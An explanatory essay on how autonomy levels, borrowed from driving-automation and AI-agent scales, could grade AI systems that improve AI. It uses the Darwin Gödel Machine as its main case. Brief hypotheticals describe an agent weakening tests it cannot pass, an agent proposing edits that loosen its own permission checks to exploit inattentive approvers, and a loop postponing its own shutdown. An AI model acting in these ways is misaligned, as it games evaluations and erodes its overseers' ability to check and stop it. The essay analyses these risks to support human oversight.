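# Autonomy levels for AI systems that improve AI: what the scales grade and which human functions should define them

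## What is an AI improvement loop, and what would an autonomy level say about it?

An AI improvement loop is a repeated process that proposes changes to an AI system, tests them, and keeps or drops each one, with AI doing at least part of the work. The changes may be to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or to its harness (the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model). An autonomy level is a grade for how far such a loop runs without human decisions, much as the levels of driving automation describe how much of the driving a person still has to do.

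The usual terms are either very broad or limited to full automation, and few describe the cases in between. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the term "AI R&D automation" to any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development. That would include a researcher asking a chatbot to fix a bug in a training script. The *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 gives "recursive self-improvement" as the common name for a process that needs no human intervention. Current practice falls between the chatbot's bug fix and full automation. According to AISI, AI agents write code, run experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, while people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

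### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A small loop with published code is easier to examine than a company's research operation. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading, writing and running software. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead. They also borrow the idea of a growing population from Darwinian evolution.

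The first agent is deliberately simple. It consists of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. The loop may edit the agent's Python code, including its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the model. In principle, an agent could also rewrite a training script and train a new model, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later because of the computing it would require.

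Each round begins with the choice of a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A formula makes the choice. For an agent that solves a share α of its test tasks and already has n children that can edit code, it computes a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, against about 0.047 for a childless agent that solves 20%, so the better agent is roughly ten times as likely to be chosen. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, nearly the same as the other agent's.

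A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, and writes a feature request for one improvement. The parent implements the request in its own codebase, producing a new variant of the agent, called the child.

The child's score comes from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Testing is expensive (about $350 for 60 tasks), so it is done in stages. The first ten tasks test whether the child can edit a codebase at all. If it can, it gets 50 more. Only a child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140.

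Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. About half of the children met that condition, and the loop discarded the rest. Keeping the weaker ones mattered, since two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The changes were sensible, routine engineering improvements. The agent gained a way to view selected lines of a file and to replace a single string, and it began retrying when its first attempt had changed only test files. The gains carried over when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, with the first agent scoring 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%.

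### Seven functions and who performs them

One part of this process is well described as an AI improving itself. But the work in any improvement loop divides into seven functions, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine the AI did not perform most of them.

| Function | What it covers | Who performs it in the Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Deciding what the loop should make better | People: skill at coding tasks |
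| Defining the search space | Deciding which changes the loop may try | People: the agent's own Python code, with the model and the archive rules off limits |
| Proposing variants | Thinking up and building candidate versions | AI: o1 suggests a change and the parent agent writes it |
| Setting the evaluation | Choosing the tests and the scoring rule | People: SWE-bench, in stages of 10, 60 and 200 tasks |
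| Selecting variants | Deciding which versions to keep and build on | A fixed rule that people wrote: the editing check and the weighting formula |
| Deploying results | Putting a selected variant into use | Nobody: people kept the agents out of real use |
| Starting or stopping the loop | Deciding when it runs and when it ends | People start it, and a fixed limit of 80 rounds ends it |

Some of these table entries are simplified. The AI proposes variants, but the prompt that Zhang and colleagues wrote for o1 steers every proposal. They tell o1 to propose one improvement to general coding ability, forbid fixes that suit only a particular repository, and warn against a kind of loop that can leave the agent stuck. Humans also chose the search space, but it leaves the AI a great deal of room because Python can express any computation, and the models choose where to look within it.

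Deployment is unusual among the rows because a person held this function by choosing not to deploy. Zhang and colleagues did not use the evolved agents in real development environments. A company could run the same loop and automatically ship the best agent every week. The earlier steps would stay the same, but the human role would be considerably smaller. Inside the loop, archived agents are used, since any of them may write the next generation. Whether an agent's changes make later improvements better (recursive gain) is a separate question from who decides what.

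Zhang and colleagues also monitored the agents' performance and code changes while everything ran in isolated sandboxes with time limits. They had reason to look closely because o1 had access to SWE-bench's private tests when it diagnosed a failure, and could have passed on the answers. They read logs and modifications by hand and found no hard-coded solutions. The table does not list this kind of auditing as a separate function, but the power to stop a loop is of little use to people who don't know what the loop is doing.

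### Decisions that people made in advance

Selection is the hardest row to grade, because parents are selected by a formula during the two-week run, not by a person or an AI. The formula is a human judgement that Zhang and colleagues made once, before the run started.

Anyone who designs a scale has to decide how to count selection by a rule that a person fixed before the run. If the scale considers only whether anyone intervened during the run, selection counts as automatic and the loop gets a higher grade. But then a loop that picks its parents at random gets the same credit as one in which a model reads and evaluates every variant. If the scale instead traces each rule back to its author, selection counts as a human function, and a laboratory where an engineer reviews every variant is graded the same on selection as one where nobody has checked in for two weeks. A third category for rules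 fixed in advance avoids both problems, but it makes the scale more complicated and requires graders to know who wrote each rule.

The category would matter because the selection rule had a large effect on the results. Zhang and colleagues reran the loop with other selection rules and the same starting agent. When the rule always chose the highest scorer as the parent, the best agent reached 39.7% instead of 50.0%. When they removed the archive, so that each agent could only build on the latest working version, the best agent reached 23.0%. People had made this choice beforehand, and it accounted for the difference between a gain of three points and a gain of thirty. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference, since three repeats of the full system on Polyglot, a second coding benchmark, had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, and the version without an archive fell far behind there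 too.

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit its own selection rule, and its successors differ in what they leave fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a new rule, also written by people. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search with a measure based on clades, where a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. In Hyperagents, another successor, the AI can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Someone who watched only the runs would see little human activity in any of these systems, and would miss that the AI in Hyperagents can change parts that people fixed in the other two.

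### A capable agent is not an autonomous loop

Autonomy is how far a system works without human decisions, while capability is how well it performs a task, whoever directs it. Reports of high scores tend to confuse the two, but the experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine include a clear case of each without the other.

In April 2025 the best open-source agent with a verified SWE-bench result was OpenHands + CodeAct v2.1, which people had designed by hand. Running on the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, it solved 51.0% of the 200 tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, two more tasks than the best agent from their loop. So human engineers and a largely automatic search produced agents with practically the same capability. The version of the loop without an archive gave people the same role as the full system did. They set the objective, the search space and the tests, and a rule did the selecting,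 but after 80 rounds this version had barely improved on the agent it started from.

OpenHands is quite autonomous when it fixes a bug, since it chooses its own steps, but its improvement depended on people. An agent that needs no help with its tasks may still need people for every change to its design, so anyone grading autonomy has to specify whether the grade covers the agent's work on tasks or the process of improving the agent.

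### Ten levels, from undersea robots

Engineers were grading automation long before language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how a person's control over remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms varies with the degree of automation. Their report introduced a ten-level scale that later writers still use as a starting point.

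At the bottom of the scale, the person does everything without help from the computer. One level up, the computer lists all the options and the person chooses. Around the middle, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and one level higher it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At the top, the computer decides and acts alone and ignores the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) returned to the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* and posed the designer's problem as a question that suits improvement loops well: "which system functions should be automated and to what extent?"

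A graded scale can distinguish degrees of human control that a plain split between manual and automatic misses. At the veto level, a person with thirty seconds to object has some control, but less than one whose signature the machine must wait for. An improvement loop could use either arrangement for selection or deployment. The ten levels are less useful for describing the formula in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because they don't separate a fixed rule from a machine's own judgement. There was little reason to do so in 1978, when nearly everything a computer "decided" came from a rule that somebody had programmed.

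Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace a lineage from this scale through the car industry's levels of driving automation to recent proposals for grading AI agents. People want a similar scale for AI research largely because the terms used to discuss it are imprecise. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same "self-" terms used for both a model that rereads its draft and an agent that rewrites its own codebase. They report that people still audit the outcomes in nearly all of that work. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, addresses the practical question this confusion raises, which is how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement.

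Even careful descriptions can leave out what people did. Zhang and colleagues list their safeguards and fixed rules in detail, yet in an appendix on costs they credit their results to "fully autonomous self-improvement without human intervention". Company statements give outsiders less detail. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments "as directed by humans". That phrase could mean that a person chose every experiment, or that someone set a goal and returned days later for the results.

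## What do the driving-automation levels grade, and does the comparison hold?

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, grades driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE, an engineering association that writes standards for the aerospace and vehicle industries, published the first edition in 2014. Each level describes how a person and a driving system divide the work of driving, not how well either of them drives.

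### The task, the domain and the fallback

SAE calls this work the dynamic driving task. It covers everything a person must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel.

Only sustained work counts as automation. Automatic emergency braking acts briefly and leaves the driver's job unchanged, so a car with only this feature is at Level 0. Conventional cruise control is at Level 0 too, because it holds a speed without responding to traffic.

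A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day and only on specified roads. The fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves its domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or a person or the system brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, for example on the shoulder.

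| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
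| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road constantly and correct the system's mistakes. At Level 3 the driver can stop watching but must respond when the system signals for help, and the system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after the signal. SAE illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can notice without monitoring it. At Level 4 nobody has to respond, so the person in the driver's seat may be asleep. Level 5 removes the limits on the domain, so the system can drive anywhere a typically skilled human could.

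The levels therefore depend on who drives, who watches, who handles the fallback and where the feature works, not on driving skill. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, since no passenger has to take over. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs far better technology, yet it has the lower number. SAE acknowledges that the division of work and the domain are independent, and that it merged them into one scale for simplicity. A full description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has to give both the level and the domain.

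### How a feature gets its level

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. According to SAE, no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. The level stays the same even when actual use differs from the design. If the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car falls asleep, the car is still at Level 3 and that person is still officially the fallback. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even if a test driver supervises every trip.

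This convention makes sense for a product with an owner's manual, because buyers can learn from the level what the manufacturer expects of them. It would be much less informative for an improvement loop inside a company, because outsiders mostly want to know what people actually do, and the level wouldn't reflect that. If the company designed a loop to run unattended but had engineers check every variant during a long trial, the loop would still be graded as unattended. A loop designed around human review would also keep its lower grade after the reviewers had stopped reading.

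SAE also warns against reading the numbers as a ranking, in which Level 4 would be "better" than Level 2. There are no levels in between, such as 2.5, so a feature that can pull over by itself in most situations but sometimes needs the driver is at Level 3. Levels apply to individual features, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. A newer edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), rewords the short descriptions of the levels but still defines them by roles. SAE notes in this edition that the document is not a safety standard.

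SAE International does not approve "autonomous" or "self-driving" as terms for driving automation. It explains that robotics and AI researchers used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently. People later broadened the word to mean "automated", which obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help such as data from other vehicles. Some people use "autonomous" only for Level 5, others use it for every level, and some US state laws use it for roughly Level 3 and above. In law, autonomy means self-government, but SAE points out that even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands.

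That last objection is weaker for an improvement loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine also follows an algorithm, but its agents write code that nobody specified, and that code affects what later agents can do. "Autonomy" is a reasonable word for this, though the older complaint about vagueness still applies unless the speaker says which function is meant.

### Matching the parts of a loop

Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, compares the driving levels with software that an AI rewrites, such as the code that decides what a server keeps in its cache. Tan focuses mainly on who may change a system rather than who runs it, and uses driving as a precedent. The examples are ordinary computer systems, so applying the comparison to AI that improves AI requires a further inference.

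SAE counts a part of driving as automated whenever hardware or software performs it, whether an engineer wrote the rule or a model learned it. By that standard, the formula that selects parents in the Darwin Gödel Machine is automation. SAE leaves conventional cruise control at Level 0 because it doesn't respond to traffic. A scale for AI systems that improve AI could likewise leave a rule that picked parents at random at Level 0, because it would ignore the results. The actual formula responds to every agent's score, so it would still count as automation.

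Occasional human help would not lower the grade either. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through the vehicle's cameras and tells it that the object is an empty bag. The vehicle stays at Level 4 because it still does all the driving. A researcher who occasionally answers an agent's questions would be in a similar position to the remote worker, though their answers can redirect weeks of work.

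Proposing and selecting variants are the closest counterparts to steering and braking, since both continue as long as the loop runs. Evaluation is harder to match to a driving function. Scoring each variant is part of the running process, but somebody also has to decide what makes a variant good, and the dynamic driving task doesn't include deciding what makes driving good.

Tan compares the operational design domain to a boundary that people own. The boundary includes the system's purpose, its objective and the conditions that no change may violate. The AI has full authority to rewrite code inside the boundary and none outside it. The comparison helps because a term like "fully automatic" means little until someone specifies the boundary. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the boundary encloses only the agent's Python code.

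The match is imperfect because a driving domain mostly describes surroundings, such as rain or a type of road, while a search space describes what the loop may do. A loop can stay within its search space and still end up in conditions that nobody planned for, for example when its agents have become so good that the tests no longer distinguish them. Level 3 and 4 driving features monitor their limits and do not engage outside them. Tan wants something similar for software, an "escalation detector" that detects when adjusting the settings no longer helps and the code needs rewriting. Tan considers this self-assessment harder than the competence it assesses. An improvement loop would also need a detector for tests that have stopped measuring anything useful.

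Tan's fallback, the equivalent of a car parking on the shoulder, is to switch back to a verified version that does not use AI. If new code fails, the system returns to the old code, and it should never do worse than the old code would have. This works only if the switch is quick and reversible and the new version has not corrupted data that the old one needs.

An AI system that is being improved usually has no non-AI version to return to, so the nearest equivalent is an earlier version that people have tested. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive holds many earlier agents, but nothing in the loop automatically reverts to one when something goes wrong. A parked car is usually close to harmless, but reverting to an earlier agent does not undo what the later one did while it was in use, such as deleting files or publishing faulty code.

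SAE's rules for switching a system off deserve more caution than the rest. Driving systems up to Level 3 disengage immediately when the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5, they may delay to protect the passengers, for instance until the car has left a convoy too tightly spaced for a human to drive in safely. If an improvement loop could postpone a shutdown until its own software determined that stopping was safe, people would have given up part of the stopping function.

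Even in a Level 5 car, the passenger decides where to go. Tan treats this choice as the counterpart of purpose, and argues that an AI may change how a system pursues its purpose but never the purpose itself. J3016 supports this less firmly than Tan suggests. SAE excludes the choice of destination from the driving task, so no level depends on it. SAE also recognizes that a taxi or delivery fleet may automate its timing, routes and even destinations, within purposes that a human dispatcher defines, without changing the cars' level.

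A scale for improvement loops that copied this exclusion would give the same grade to a loop whose objective a person wrote in detail and to one that picked its own targets every week under an instruction to "make the model better". Tan avoids this problem by requiring in the definition that a human own the purpose. That is a sensible rule for designers, but a scale meant to describe real loops also needs a way to record cases that break it.

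### The car and the fleet

Tan's most useful observation is that the comparison should distinguish a self-driving car from the process that improves its software. The car runs fixed software on the road. The company collects records from its cars, develops a new version offline, tests it in simulation and sends it out as an update. Tan concludes that autonomy is a property of this maintenance process, not of the car.

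J3016 does not grade the company's update process. A Level 4 taxi could get every update from human engineers, and a Level 2 car could get updates that an AI had written, tested and approved. Similarly, OpenHands fixed bugs on its own while people improved it. Applying the driving levels to an improvement loop requires asking who runs the company's update process, who monitors it and who handles its failures.

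Tan goes further and treats the fleet process as an example of AI rewriting its own system, but gives no evidence of which decisions in that process engineers still make. Records, simulations and staged updates are compatible with almost any division of labour between people and AI.

### When the human's job is to watch

Tan also borrows a warning from the car industry that Level 2 is the worst arrangement, because the system works well enough for drivers to trust it but leaves them responsible for its failures, and they watch less carefully as it gets better. Tan cites no measurements for this, but American crash investigators have collected some relevant evidence.

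The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated Tesla's Level 2 system from June 2022 to April 2024 (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). It analysed 956 crashes reported by the end of August 2023 and set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. In 211 of the remaining 467 (45%), the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

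Fortune (2022) reported NHTSA's finding that drivers often had their hands on the wheel before a crash, as the car required, but still took no action. In crashes with video, they should have seen the emergency vehicles ahead an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before impact. The steering-wheel check measured where drivers' hands were, so they could pass it without paying attention.

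Drivers can stay distracted even when the car tracks their gaze. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two fatal crashes of Ford cars using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. According to CNN (2026), neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered away. The NTSB found that a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver could look away repeatedly without setting it off. One driver was intoxicated and using a phone, which makes that crash weaker evidence about ordinary drivers.

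These investigations establish that a person formally in charge of watching may not be watching, and that a check on behaviour can miss this. The car's level does not reveal it, because under SAE's definitions a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver. The investigations do not show that Level 2 is the worst level. They begin with crashes, so they leave out the occasions when a driver noticed a mistake and corrected it, and NHTSA's count gives no crash rate to compare with unassisted driving.

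It is less clear how far this applies to people who review AI-made changes. Their job is easier in some ways, because they have time to run more tests, ask a colleague or come back the next day. But a reviewer may miss a flaw even after reading every line of a code change, whereas the hazards in NHTSA's 211 crashes gave an attentive driver time to respond.

The clearest parallel is between a driver keeping both hands on the wheel and a reviewer clicking "approve". Each act proves only that the person completed a required step, not that they were paying attention. A company that reports human approval of every change has therefore not shown that its reviewers would reject a bad one. It could test this by inserting changes with known faults and counting how many the reviewers catch. The crash figures are a reason to run that test, but not a basis for predicting its result.

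Tan advises relying on a tested fallback instead of asking a person to take over under time pressure. Tan says the car industry came to a similar conclusion, because handing control back to the driver proved so awkward that Level 4 became a more practical goal than Level 3. A fallback helps only after something has detected a failure, so it doesn't protect against a harmful change that passes every test. A company would most want an attentive reviewer for that kind of change.

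### Where the comparison breaks down

A Level 4 car's mistake may injure people, but the car does not build a successor with the same fault, as an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine can. Suppose one agent acquires a habit of weakening tests that it cannot pass. Its children start with the same code, and if they score well, the formula will make them more likely to be chosen as parents. Removing the original agent later would not remove the habit from its descendants.

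One bad update can also give a whole fleet of cars the same fault, but that fault spreads through the manufacturer, and the affected cars do not write the next update. J3016 has no concept for inherited errors because its fallback deals with one vehicle on one trip. In an improvement loop, a fallback has to include either tracing a flaw through the generations or restarting from a version that predates it.

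The parts of the driving task have also barely changed in decades, and SAE can use the typically skilled human driver as its reference for Level 5. AI research has no comparable reference because its methods change, different researchers are good at different things, and a successful loop makes some of its own tasks obsolete. A top level defined as "no limits on the domain" would be hard to interpret, because nobody can list the conditions that an unlimited research system should handle.

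Software has one advantage over cars. Tan notes that computer systems can be tested reliably and with few resources, which makes new code easier to check than a car was in simulation. This is true of a scheduler that must run faster without losing jobs, but less so of a language model that is supposed to become more honest or better at research, because a benchmark may capture only part of that goal.

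The hardest difference to fix is that a loop may be able to change its own boundary. A manufacturer defines a driving feature's domain and chooses its tests, and the feature cannot change either. An AI with permission to redesign a whole system can change the checks meant to catch its mistakes. Tan asks who would then check the checker, and answers that a person must still be able to audit the new checks, which limits any redesign to what people can understand. Without such a limit, a label like "Level 4 within its domain" would be a poor guide to the loop's next version, since both the domain and the tests could have changed.

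## What do the published levels of AI agent autonomy add?

An AI agent resembles an improvement loop more closely than a car does, because it works on software and can run for hours on a short instruction. Morris and colleagues proposed one of the first autonomy scales for such systems in 2023, alongside a separate scale for capability. Their six levels run from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability allows the higher levels but doesn't require them, so people may still use a very capable system as a tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy in this proposal as a separable deployment choice. Later scales differ mainly in what they measure.

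### Grading the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. To illustrate this, it describes five ways an agent could prepare a report on the economic impact of generative AI, given the same request, model, tools and computer. The last column of the table extends the paper's roles to an agent that edits its own harness.

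| Level | User's role | Preparing the report | Editing the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the work; the agent helps on request | An engineer decides on each edit and asks the agent for code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over any task | The engineer and the agent each write some of the edits |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for feedback and preferences | The agent writes the edits and asks which weaknesses to work on |
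| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent | The engineer accepts or rejects finished edits |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone; the user can read logs and use an emergency off-switch | The engineer watches the run and can end it |

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit an agent with evidence that it behaves at a certain level and no higher. An outside body, such as AISI or the nonprofit evaluator METR, would test the agent and certify the maximum level at which it may operate. The certificate would cover only the tested combination of model, prompts, tools and environment.

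The certificates are partly meant to improve safety policies under which companies check only whether an agent can finish a dangerous task alone. Feng and colleagues imagine a Level 5 agent that earns money by itself and a Level 4 agent that fails without its user. If the Level 4 agent needs only one click of approval to succeed, the two pose similar risks. Likewise, an improvement loop that pauses each night for a click of approval poses similar risks to one that never pauses, if the approval is always given.

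Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a chosen pass mark, a person or another AI gives it more help in each round until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level. This partly undoes their separation of autonomy from capability, because an agent that fails alone gets a lower level than one that succeeds alone. If the Darwin Gödel Machine were tested this way with a pass mark of 40% on SWE-bench, the full loop would be at Level 5 but the version without an archive would not, even though people did the same work in both.

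*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the orchestration code that runs an agent instead of observing the agent at work, which avoids the costs and risks of a live test. Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how a user and an agent interact. For an improvement loop, however, the code would reveal any selection rule that people had fixed in advance. If the agent can rewrite that code, inspectors have to check it repeatedly.

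### Grading tasks and control over the program

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to agents in general. At A.0, the system acts only as directed by its principal, which is usually one or more people but sometimes another AI. At A.3, the system does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. An A.4 system can do everything in certain circumstances, and an A.5 system needs no oversight in any circumstances.

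Their examples don't settle whether starting and stopping a system counts as human involvement, which makes these levels hard to apply to a loop. They place AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, at A.3 because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems, although it chooses every move itself. They place a Waymo self-driving car at A.4, although a passenger has to request the trip. The Darwin Gödel Machine belongs at about A.3 if starting and stopping count, as they do for AlphaGo, but it could be at A.4 if only the work in between matters. On Feng's scale it would be at Level 5, since nobody had to do anything during the run.

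Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade three properties separately from autonomy: efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. They give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools the same autonomy grade as AlphaGo, but higher grades on the other three properties.

For an improvement loop, this arrangement puts some human functions on scales other than autonomy. An agent that generates its own goals reaches the top of the goal-complexity scale, so a loop that sets its own objective would score high there. Deployment would mostly affect the efficacy grade. A loop confined to a sandbox and one that releases its agents to customers could have the same autonomy grade if neither asked for permission, but the second could do far more outside the company.

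*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much of a program's flow the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it selects a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it creates and runs new code.

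This scale fits harness editing in one respect, because the system decides which functions exist only at the top level, while people still decide this at the level below. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had two tools that people had written, and its descendants wrote better ones. But any coding agent writes and runs new code when it fixes a bug, so an agent that only fixes bugs would share the top level with one that redesigns itself.

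Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent more narrowly, as one that writes and executes code "beyond predefined constraints". The Darwin Gödel Machine would not qualify, because it worked in a sandbox and could not alter its model or archive rules. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, because complete freedom to write and run code could let a system override human control. They support this with a review of products and literature, not with measured rates of harm at each level. For a self-editing agent, the argument depends heavily on whether the constraints are in code that the agent can change.

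### When an agent edits its own harness

Feng's roles work well when one engineer deals directly with the agent. An engineer who accepts or rejects each edit is an approver, and one who follows the logs, ready to stop the agent, is an observer. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and agree to everything, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more autonomy. An agent that edits itself could easily do so by proposing an edit that loosens its own permission checks.

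The user is harder to identify in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Feng and colleagues define a user as the human or AI that makes the initial request. By that definition, the parent agent's user is o1, the model that writes the feature request. The parent then works without further input, so it operates at Level 5 with another AI as its user. This correctly describes the two pieces of software but leaves out the people who built the loop.

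Ordinary products can also run with no user present. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. On business platforms, people typically design agents with AI help, and this design work is at Level 1 or 2. Once deployed, the agent often runs at Levels 3 to 5, and an event such as a new email can start it without anyone involved. The index therefore grades design and operation separately. Staufer and colleagues also found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, although Feng's Level 5 assumes an off-switch.

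An improvement loop could start in the same way, such as when a benchmark score dropped. The people who chose the benchmark would have done so months earlier and might never send the agent a request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar division of work at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. Nuro runs research agents overnight to try to raise evaluation scores, and people review the finished code changes in the morning, which makes them approvers. Whoever designed the evaluation has at least as much influence as the reviewers over which changes reach them, but has none of the five roles.

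A third difficulty is that a harness edit remains in effect after the request that prompted it. The agent's work in Feng's example ends with a report, but a harness edit changes the agent that will handle the next request. An engineer who approves an edit that removes an approval prompt acts as an approver in this round but becomes an observer in the next.

Feng and colleagues say that a new tool or another technical change can invalidate a certificate, which the developer would then have to renew, perhaps through a faster procedure for minor updates. A loop that edits prompts and tools makes such a change in every round, so certificates would have trouble keeping up. Certifying the loop instead of each agent would be more practical, but only while the agent cannot change the permission checks.

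Liu and colleagues built Feng's levels into a risk-rating tool for companies and found they also needed other measures. An agent is automatically placed in the highest of three risk tiers if it is at Level 5 or gets the top score on any of twelve other dimensions, which include whether its actions are reversible and whether it runs in a continuous autonomous feedback loop. An unattended improvement loop would therefore get the highest rating even if its user nominally had a more active role than at Level 5. Their "persistence" dimension is less helpful here because it concerns what an agent remembers, not what it has changed in its own code.

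### How people supervise agents in practice

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's decision, but Anthropic concluded from a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, that the model, the user and the product determine autonomy together. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in over 40%. So the same product could operate at different levels depending on the user.

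Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Their supervision doesn't fit Feng's upper levels, because they let the agent run and redirected it when they wanted to. An approver waits for the agent to ask, and a Level 5 observer can only shut it off. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

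The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns grew much, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which supports the view that autonomy does not depend on capability alone.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are individual actions by agents, in this case ones its customers had built. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them. The true share is probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), and improvement loops are closer to the complex end.

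A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. In an improvement loop, planning would include setting the objective and the evaluation, while writing the variants would be part of how the work is done. A single role such as "collaborator" would hide this division. The study leaves out non-interactive runs, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and which would usually include overnight improvement loops.

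People may also misunderstand the role a developer has given them. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites research in which some participants did not realize when they needed to take over from an agent.

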